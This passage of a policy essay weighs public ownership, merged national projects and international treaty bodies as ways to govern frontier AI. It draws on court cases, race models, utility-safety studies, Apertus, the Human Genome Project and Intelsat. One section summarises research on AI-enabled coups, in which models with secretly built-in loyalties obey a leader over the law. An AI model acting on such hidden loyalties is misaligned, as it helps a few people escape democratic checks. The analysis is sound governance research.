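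The Californian court's August order called the government's evidence for the measures "slim". But the order covered only the first designation, and on 3 September a senior official announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Three weeks later the appeals court in Washington agreed. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

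This case gives reason to doubt that public control would make AI developers more careful, because the state wanted fewer restrictions and the company wanted more. Anthropic could afford to refuse. The contract's full $200 million was little more than 1% of its revenue in the first half of the year, and it went on to hold a record stock market listing. If Anthropic had been state-owned and the state had decided whom it served, its managers would have had no other customers to turn to. They could have resigned, but they probably would have had no right to sue.

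The same government has also got what it wanted by agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar arrangements from 2024. Allowing testing is a much smaller concession than giving up conditions of use, so these agreements don't show that agreement would have worked in Anthropic's case.

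### Taking over whole companies

Some heads of AI companies have expected the government to go beyond giving orders and nationalise AI. Altman said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said in June that he had spent six months warning technology executives about nationalisation. He thought companies were inviting it by boasting about how many workers AI had let them dismiss.

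The American journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in a column for the news site Zeteo titled *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that must not stay in the hands of oligarchs. He quotes people in the industry, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, on the danger of extinction, and finds it nihilistic that they keep working on AI. He also cites the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for one government power doesn't make smaller harms legal, but he is right that the threshold is high.

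In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) responds to the many readers who took an earlier column as a call to bail out AI companies. He writes that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". He had not known that France paid large sums to the owners of the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. He sees the issue as a contest over sovereignty that the public must win, and names the Defense Production Act as the means.

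In an earlier article in his newsletter, Forever Wars, Ackerman conceded that the act might not allow outright nationalisation. He suggested using it to set contract prices "just pennies shy of confiscatory", taking failing companies into receivership, restoring the expired power to requisition property and, if necessary, adding judges to the Supreme Court. The American constitution also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. At the prices of autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have cost about $2.75 trillion, or nearly 14 years of federal research spending.

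Seizing the shares without compensation would save the $2.75 trillion but not the running costs. Anthropic has committed to pay cloud companies at least $475 billion, and a new public owner would have to honour those contracts, renegotiate them or break them. It could keep selling Claude to cover these costs, but it would then still face pressure from customers. Private investors would also stop funding any American developer they expected the state to seize. That might slow AI development, which Ackerman would presumably welcome, but it might also send researchers and money abroad.

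Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former IMF economist, made a milder case in The Business Times in May. They proposed nationalising parts of the industry, or at least putting much of its equity under public ownership, according to *Kopi Time E178*, a DBS podcast episode in which they discuss the article. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarises their reasons most fully, then disagrees with them.

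Baig and Annett compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control and regulate by treaty because it can destroy a city as well as power one. They argue that AI may deserve the same treatment if it carries a comparable risk. They also fear that a few firms will turn economic power into political power. And they think the public deserves a share of the profits, because decades of public research made modern AI possible and the models learned from data that everyone produced. They would pay out this share like the returns of a sovereign wealth fund.

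Khanna accepts that these are real concerns but thinks the nuclear comparison fails, because inspectors can fence off a reactor and count uranium, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread to universities, free Chinese models and millions of laptops. He also argues that the case for state control is strongest for frontier models, weak for chips and data centres, and weakest for the thousands of small firms that build applications on other people's models. Even for frontier models, he expects state ownership to produce slower and less capable AI, because bureaucracies favour caution over quick experiments, and he would rather have the state act as referee.

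His point about leaks applies to models that already exist. The next frontier model will need hundreds of thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a city, and these buildings are nearly as easy to find as a reactor. People also disagree about whether slow, cautious bureaucracies are a drawback. Someone who fears losing control of AI would see Khanna's prediction as a reason to nationalise, provided foreign developers slowed down as well. Other governments are putting public money into AI too. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* lists the European Union, Britain, the Gulf states and China, and says none of them wants to depend entirely on private or foreign infrastructure.

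### One merged national project

A government that owned several AI companies could end the race between them by merging them, but ownership alone would not end it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a merger in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence.

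Aschenbrenner gave three main reasons for government control. First, private companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies, but the security services might. Second, a weapon-like technology needs a proper chain of command, backed by the courts, Congress and the constitution, rather than control at the whim of a chief executive. Third, a secure lead over China would give the project time to slow down at the most dangerous moment and work on safety. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily, much as Boeing and Lockheed work for the defence department, rather than being seized by force. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and civilian uses would return to private companies later.

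Merging the five leading American developers would pool about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. The largest developer had 1.7 million. In Gan's model, research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the merged project could move almost twice as fast as the largest company. It could use that speed to build a lead and then use the extra time to be more cautious, as Aschenbrenner hopes, or it could just reach advanced AI sooner.

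In Gan's model, a single owner of all three laboratories would choose the pace of the common rule, because that pace maximises their joint profit. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. But if a foreign laboratory was as capable as the merged one, the two would race, and the chance would be 53%. Most of the benefit of merging is lost unless the foreign rival is far behind or also agrees to slow down.

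Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought examined the case for combining Western AGI projects into one in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the effect on the international race unclear. A merged project would end racing among Western companies and might have a longer lead over China. But if a Manhattan Project for AI were announced or discovered, it could also persuade the Chinese government that AGI was decisive and lead it to start its own. The effect on security was also unclear, because a merged project would have fewer sites to guard and more help from the state but would be the world's most attractive target for spies.

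Hadshar and her colleagues were more worried about power, because a single project would have no competitors to expose or resist its abuses. For this reason, they tentatively concluded that merging would be a mistake, but they stressed that a well-designed single project might be better than badly run competition.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a few people could use a merged, government-run AI project to seize power. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and coups fail when enough of them refuse. AI that can do their work removes this obstacle. The danger is greatest if the systems obey a particular leader rather than the law, if someone has secretly built such a loyalty into them, or if only a small group has access to the strongest models. A merged project in a secret facility would come close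 to meeting the last condition.

Aschenbrenner would answer that a private company in the same position has even fewer checks on it than a government. That is a good answer if only one company is going to reach superintelligence, but much less convincing while several are a few months apart. The paper's remedies also apply to both public and private developers. They include training AI to refuse illegal orders, letting outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and giving several branches of government access to the same capabilities. A government that had just punished a supplier for restricting the government's use of AI would have to accept those restrictions on itself.

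### Whether public owners are more careful

No country has nationalized or privatized a frontier AI developer, so the best evidence on whether public owners take fewer risks comes from other industries.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied American nuclear power stations. From the late 1990s, as many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set each utility's prices to cover its costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit. Some officials feared that these companies would neglect safety.

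Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that weren't. This controls for constant differences between the two groups and for industry-wide trends. The measures included emergency shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. Safety did not get worse on these measures after the sales, and on some of them it improved. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that the sold reactors also produced about 10% more electricity, mainly because they were offline less often.

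Most of the sellers were already private companies with shareholders, though New York's state power authority also sold two reactors, so the study is not a clean comparison of public and private owners, as people sometimes cite it. The sales mainly changed how much the owner depended on the market. That makes the result more relevant here, since it is evidence that market pressure can increase without making a dangerous industry less safe.

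But a reactor's owner has a financial reason to prevent faults that an AI developer largely lacks. A one-gigawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million in revenue for each day it is shut, whereas a developer can often keep selling a faulty model. Nuclear operators also face a strong regulator with inspectors on site and decades of experience of what goes wrong. And since no American reactor melted down in those years, Hausman could measure only small incidents, which may be a poor guide to the risk of a large one.

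*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares publicly and privately owned facilities subject to the same laws. It covers more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act, and over 4,200 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act.

| Compared with private owners | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|
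| Breaking the rules | 9% more likely to be out of compliance | 14% more health violations |
| Other breaches | 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation | 29% more likely to commit a monitoring violation |
| Penalties after a breach | 20% less likely to receive a fine | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to politics. A private firm that breaks the rules may lose money, and complying often costs less than fighting the regulator. A public utility has to ask voters or councillors for the money to replace its pipes, can complain to politicians about the regulator, and pays any fine with public money. Regulators know this and punish public bodies less.

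The study compares different facilities rather than the same facility under two owners, so some of the gap may come from unmeasured differences between them. For example, public utilities may have taken on the places with the oldest pipes because no private company wanted them. The gaps are also modest, and late water tests are far less serious than a catastrophe. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that an owner without shareholders will be careful of its own accord. The explanation should carry over to AI fairly well, because a ministry that ran the country's only frontier laboratory would be much more powerful than a town's waterworks, and so harder to fine.

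American nuclear weapons sites show the risk of letting the state largely supervise itself. The Department of Energy sets and enforces most of the nuclear safety rules at its own weapons plants. In 1988, after years of contamination, Congress created an independent board to oversee the plants, but the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary can reject. A nationalised AI developer would need an inspector outside the minister's chain of command with the power to stop a training run. If the project were secret for military reasons, the inspector would find it difficult even to learn that there was a run to stop.

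## Public laboratories and international projects

A government can build its own laboratory, alone or with other governments, instead of taking over a private developer. Public and charitable laboratories already develop AI with no shareholders and few paying customers. None has reached the frontier, largely because they have few chips.

### How far behind the public laboratories are

Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus model with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes training a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable connections) on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations in total. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released two months earlier, took about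 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 80 times as many.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its Olmo models together with their training data and code. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, performed nearly as well as an Alibaba model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. In August 2025 the institute won $152 million to develop more open models, with $75 million from the US government's National Science Foundation and $77 million from the chipmaker Nvidia.

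LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, started in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is developing an AI with no goals of its own that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm, so that an operator can block the action. Bengio has said that this AI must be at least as capable as the system it monitors. If he is right, LawZero can demonstrate the method cheaply, but applying it to frontier systems will require funding for a frontier-sized version.

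The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academics time on government computers and on machines that companies lend. A federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but the pilot that began in 2024 was much smaller. Even the full plan would average $433 million a year, an amount Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in about four days.

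Europe has the most public computing power of these examples. According to *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, Europe's shared supercomputers held about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, when Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million. Most of the European chips were older models, so together they had the computing power of only about 14,000 H100s. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer added about 24,000 comparable chips in 2025.

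The table compares these resources with OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The LawZero figure assumes the organization spent its whole starting budget renting chips at $2 an hour for 18 months.

| Public or charitable effort | Chips, in H100 equivalents | OpenAI's chips for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 training run | Up to 1,024 | 1,660 |
| LawZero | At most about 1,100 | 1,500 |
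| American research resource, 2024 pilot | About 4,000 | 425 |
| Apertus training run | Up to 4,096 | 415 |
| European shared supercomputers, 2024 | About 14,000 | 120 |
| The same, with Jupiter | About 38,000 | 45 |

OpenAI uses about half of its chips to serve customers, so the ratios are about half as large for research alone. But climate scientists and physicists also need the public supercomputers, and many separate teams share the remaining capacity.

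Money could close much of this gap. Juijn and his colleagues estimated that a European laboratory with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" would cost €31.5 billion over three years, including buildings, electricity and 3,000 staff. Those superchips would provide as much computing power as about 900,000 H100s, more than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The three-year budget is roughly what Anthropic now spends on compute in one year. A rich country could afford such a laboratory, and a group of countries could do so easily.

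A public laboratory would have to keep spending to match the leading companies, because they keep buying chips, and it would lack their unpublished methods. Juijn and colleagues therefore advise against trying to beat American companies at their own approach. They would rather fund between three and ten neglected lines of research, such as AI systems that can be mathematically proven safe, and train large models where these help the research.

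The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, backed a "CERN for AI" in 2024, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments share. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million, about a third of one percent of the estimated cost. It has also planned €20 billion for up to five large AI data centres, but those are meant to be partnerships with companies.

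### What a laboratory behind the frontier can do

Supporters of a public option hope it would set a standard for prices and conduct, publish its research, and serve people whom companies neglect.

The effect on prices is probably the weakest of these benefits. Suppose a company charges $10 for a task that costs it $3, and a public service offers it for $4. The company has to cut its price or do the task visibly better. But if the public model is a year behind, it only pushes down prices for what models could do a year ago, and free Chinese models already make that cheap.

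Apertus is more useful as a standard of conduct. Its developers left out material from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, and applied requests made by January 2025 even to copies of the web collected years earlier. They also used a training method that skips some tokens when scoring the model, which makes it hard for the model to memorise passages. Related experiments by Fan and colleagues (2025) with small models suggest that such restraint would not ruin a company's product, at least for general knowledge, although the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were missing. These results give legislators who want to require this restraint some idea of how it would affect performance.

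The Swiss team also published the code, the data scripts and intermediate versions of the model, so other researchers can study how a behaviour develops during training. Hardly any company allows this with its best models. But findings from a model this size may not hold for one trained with 80 times as much computation.

As for neglected users, Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English. These languages included Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has about 60,000 speakers and therefore very few potential customers. By October 2026, Apertus translated into Romansh much better than before, according to persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026). The canton of Ticino uses an adapted version for its translations, the Swiss AI Initiative reports. EPFL has also used Apertus as one of the starting points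 for fully open medical models, according to Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026).

*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had been downloaded more than four million times within a year, but that weaknesses on important tasks still made it less competitive. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model repeatedly and never run it. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can work with images and sound (Swiss IT Magazine, *Apertus 1.5*). The Swiss AI Initiative calls its models competitive with the best open models of the same size, but they are still far behind the frontier.

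A laboratory with few users also learns less about its model's faults. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Apertus team, a public laboratory, arranged in September to receive feedback that Lumo users volunteer. Lumo is a commercial assistant owned by Proton, a company known for encrypted email.

### Pay, politics and one more racer

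A public laboratory that wants to get closer to the frontier has to compete with companies for staff. Juijn and colleagues put staff costs at €4.5 billion over three years, assuming an average of €500,000 a year for each employee, which is far more than public researchers and most ministers earn. They report that Google DeepMind has offered leading researchers millions of dollars in shares. Some researchers would accept lower pay in exchange for open publication or a mission they believe in, as academics do, but voters may still object to paying a programmer more than the head of government.

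*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments might steer a shared AI laboratory towards programmes that benefit their own industries. It proposes a board of national representatives that would appoint the director and set strategy but stay out of daily decisions, and cites the European Space Agency as a model for this division. But that agency also awards contracts to members' industries roughly in proportion to what each member pays, which creates the kind of incentive the proposal is meant to avoid.

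The most serious objection is that a successful public laboratory would join the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race in which a fourth laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. A public laboratory wouldn't add this danger if it stayed behind the frontier or worked only on safety. But the European proposals promise economic growth and independence from America as well as trustworthy AI, and a government that paid €31.5 billion for those reasons would expect its laboratory to catch up with the frontier.

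A public laboratory couldn't count on displacing careless developers, because Gans found that a careful rival would have to outspend them indefinitely. Openness would also be of limited help, since in the race model immediate publication removes the race only if every laboratory does it. A public laboratory that published alone would give its findings to rivals who kept theirs secret.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

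Public laboratories once kept pace with a company at the frontier of a science. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. Governments, mainly the American one, and the British charity Wellcome paid for it. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that planned to do the same in three years for $300 million.

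In response, Wellcome doubled its funding for the public project within days, and the project's leaders brought the completion date forward to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first. Both sides announced drafts at the White House in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003, two years before its original date.

The tenfold difference in cost between the Human Genome Project and Celera is misleading, because the public project's $3 billion also paid for genome maps, work on other species and years of developing sequencing machines. America's National Human Genome Research Institute puts the worldwide cost of the public draft alone at about $300 million. Celera also used the public data to assemble its own version. The company may well have been more efficient, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

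The two sides differed most in what they did with the results. The public laboratories had agreed in 1996 to post new sequences within 24 hours, for anyone to use. Celera sold access to its data, for which drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year. Academics could look up limited amounts for free but could not pass the data on. Celera's control over a gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, which took at most about two years.

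Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured the effect of Celera's restrictions by comparing about 1,700 genes that the company had controlled with genes that the public project sequenced over the same period. She also followed individual genes to see whether research on them increased when the restriction ended. Both methods suggested that Celera's rights had reduced later research and product development, such as genetic tests, by 20% to 30%. The gap remained in 2009, years after the data had become free.

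Williams couldn't tell whether the missing research was never done or whether scientists had studied other genes instead. Sampat and Williams (2019) later found that gene patents had no important effect, so the harm may have come from Celera's particular terms of access rather than from ownership in general.

Despite this result, Celera may have done more good than harm. Its restrictions covered about 6% of the roughly 28,000 genes in the study. If research on those genes fell by a quarter, the loss was about 1.5% of all research on genes, assuming equal interest in each. But Celera's challenge probably brought the whole sequence forward by a year or two. The loss stayed small because the public project existed. If Celera had been alone and kept the same terms, its restrictions would have covered every gene, with no other project about to lift them.

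The Human Genome Project supports the case for a public option in AI in one respect, because its laboratories limited what Celera could charge for and for how long. They could do this because the genome stays the same, so once the sequence was public, a free copy was as good as Celera's. A public AI model goes out of date within a year, and customers will still pay for a better one. The public project also started eight years before Celera and had comparable equipment, while public AI laboratories start far behind companies.

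Speed also posed little danger in genomics. Finishing two years early helped medicine, so a competitor that made everyone hurry was useful. In AI, a new competitor may do harm by making everyone hurry. A laboratory also can't take back a dangerous model after giving it away, whereas nobody needed to withdraw the genome after it was posted.

### Sharing a laboratory between governments

An international project could pay for more chips than most countries can afford alone. It could also give its members less reason to race one another, but only if they stopped their own projects. The main proposals differ greatly on whether members would have to do so.

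A CERN for AI would not change the race to develop frontier AI. Petropoulos and colleagues want member governments to own and direct it, with companies only advising. Votes would depend partly on how much each country invested, and major decisions would need a large majority. The first members would be European Union countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which would join to get access to computing and a share in the results. Secrecy would be the exception, and a programme director who hid information without a security reason could be removed from the programme.

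That rule suits research on reliability better than work on the most capable models. The report acknowledges this and proposes stricter security as models become more dangerous. But the laboratory could then share less as it succeeded, and sharing is much of what its members would be paying for.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, prefers the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat had customers and paid its members a return on their investment. A private American company, Comsat, managed it at first and bought the technology from other companies through competitive contracts.

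Votes depended on expected use, so the United States began with 60.1%. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed votes worth 12.5% from other members, which required some European support. If members couldn't agree within 60 days, the threshold for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe could therefore delay a budget but not block it. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

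The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite communications network alone. It shared control through Intelsat because it wanted to win over poorer countries during the Cold War and feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a network only for rich ones. AT&T's medium-altitude satellites would probably have been ready sooner, but they would have needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth and work with cheaper stations.

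This is one of the clearer cases in which a body outside the market chose a different technology from the one a company was about to build. Its reasons were political rather than about safety, and it still had to earn money. Intelsat was also fast. Its founders left the hardest questions for later, which let them sign the first agreement two years after Congress authorised it, and the network covered every continent by 1969.

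AI would be harder to share than satellite technology. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions, but few governments would allow such access to software that could help run a war. The American government also controlled the only Western rockets, so nobody could launch a rival network without its agreement, whereas private companies own nearly all of today's AI chips. But America needs its allies more than it did then, because Taiwanese factories make those chips with Dutch machines.

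### One treaty body with exclusive rights

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) is a tentative draft of a treaty. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and anyone who wanted to train a model with more than 10^27 operations would need the project's permission. Training Apertus took less than a hundredth of that, so the treaty would still let small public laboratories train models without permission.

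The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later. A country that didn't join would still get shares and access to some of the AI if it didn't train frontier models. A country that raced to train them would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

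The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. The United States could decide ordinary matters by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

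Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the full 23% and all the other shares carried votes, America would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the vote, just over two-thirds. Only the rule about founders would then restrain it, since any four of the nine could block a major decision.

The draft also includes safeguards in case a member cheats. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the computing would be outside America, and the founders' leaders would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. MacAskill argues that America might still accept because it would get help with the cost, first claim on scarce chips and a monopoly it largely controlled.

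If every capable country joined, this design would do the most to end the race, whereas a merged American project would leave foreign rivals in place. The monopoly could pause for months without losing its lead. But to keep it ahead, MacAskill also wants it to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, which he would gladly accept in exchange for the ability to pause. If China refused to join and the pause never came, the project would only have sped up the race.

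Its members would also own shares that pay profits, so they too might want the next model released soon. MacAskill himself worries mainly about slow decisions, incompetence and the concentration of power.

### Widening ownership of the companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that the leading developers remain private companies but that anyone in the world be able to buy shares in them, including foreign governments and even rivals such as China. Any one country's stake might be capped at, for example, 20%. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and a company might sell these only to citizens of countries that had accepted common rules for AI. The host government would regulate safety but promise not to seize the company.

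His main reason is that courts and investors already understand property and company law, while a new treaty organisation would take years to set up and might fail under pressure. Influential people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to protect the arrangement, and a foreign power that could share in the profits might be less desperate to win the race or sabotage the winner.

Bostrom's race model with Armstrong and Shulman supports this last point, because part-ownership would reduce enmity in the model's sense. But owning 20% of a rival country's AI company won't make a government feel much safer if it fears that country's army.

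Bostrom also argues that his model is fairer than nationalisation. An American state project would leave out the 95.8% of the world's people who are not American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. It is about 0.96 if all Americans own a project equally and nobody else owns any, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide today. The difference is small, and ownership is extremely unequal in both cases. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have little say under his model, though governments and charities could buy shares for them.

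The table sets his model beside the others.

| | CERN for AI | Early Intelsat | Treaty body | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Member governments | Member countries | Governments, with some company shares | Anyone who buys shares |
| Votes | Partly by investment | By use of the network | By shares, plus a veto for any four founders | By type of share |
| Secrecy | Only where security requires it | Members share the technology | Encrypted weights, divided among founders | Company secrets, under the host's security rules |
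| Reason to join | Computing, research, shared benefits | Service, technology, returns | Profits, chips, votes and access to trade | Profits and perhaps votes |
| Other frontier developers | Continue | Members may not build rival networks | Banned without permission | Continue, unless the host suppresses them |

Bostrom grants several other objections. America might refuse to export its best AI even to countries that owned shares, so China would probably keep its own programme. Most of the tax would go to the host country. If several companies compete, one that holds back a harmful product may just lose the sale to another. He takes no position on whether one company or several would be better, and says that every proposed model would need further measures to stop rivals.

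Anthropic's listing in 2026 tested part of the idea. It let people in many countries share in the company's profits but gave them almost no control. Wider ownership also does not relieve market pressure, because the new shareholders want growth as much as the old ones did.

The promise not to seize the company is also difficult to make credible. Bostrom proposes treaties, data centres abroad and perhaps a system of digital keys. Suppose nine countries each hold a key, and the data centres run only while at least four of them keep sending a signal. Any six countries could then stop the company by withholding their signals, but five could not. This might deter a government from taking the company for itself.

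It could also make safety rules harder to enforce. If the host government blocked a model and the company lost $150 billion in value, foreign owners with a 60% stake would lose $90 billion. They might demand compensation under the same treaties or threaten to withhold their signals. The guarantee would have to cover seizure but not safety orders, and a government that wanted control of the company could call a seizure a safety order.
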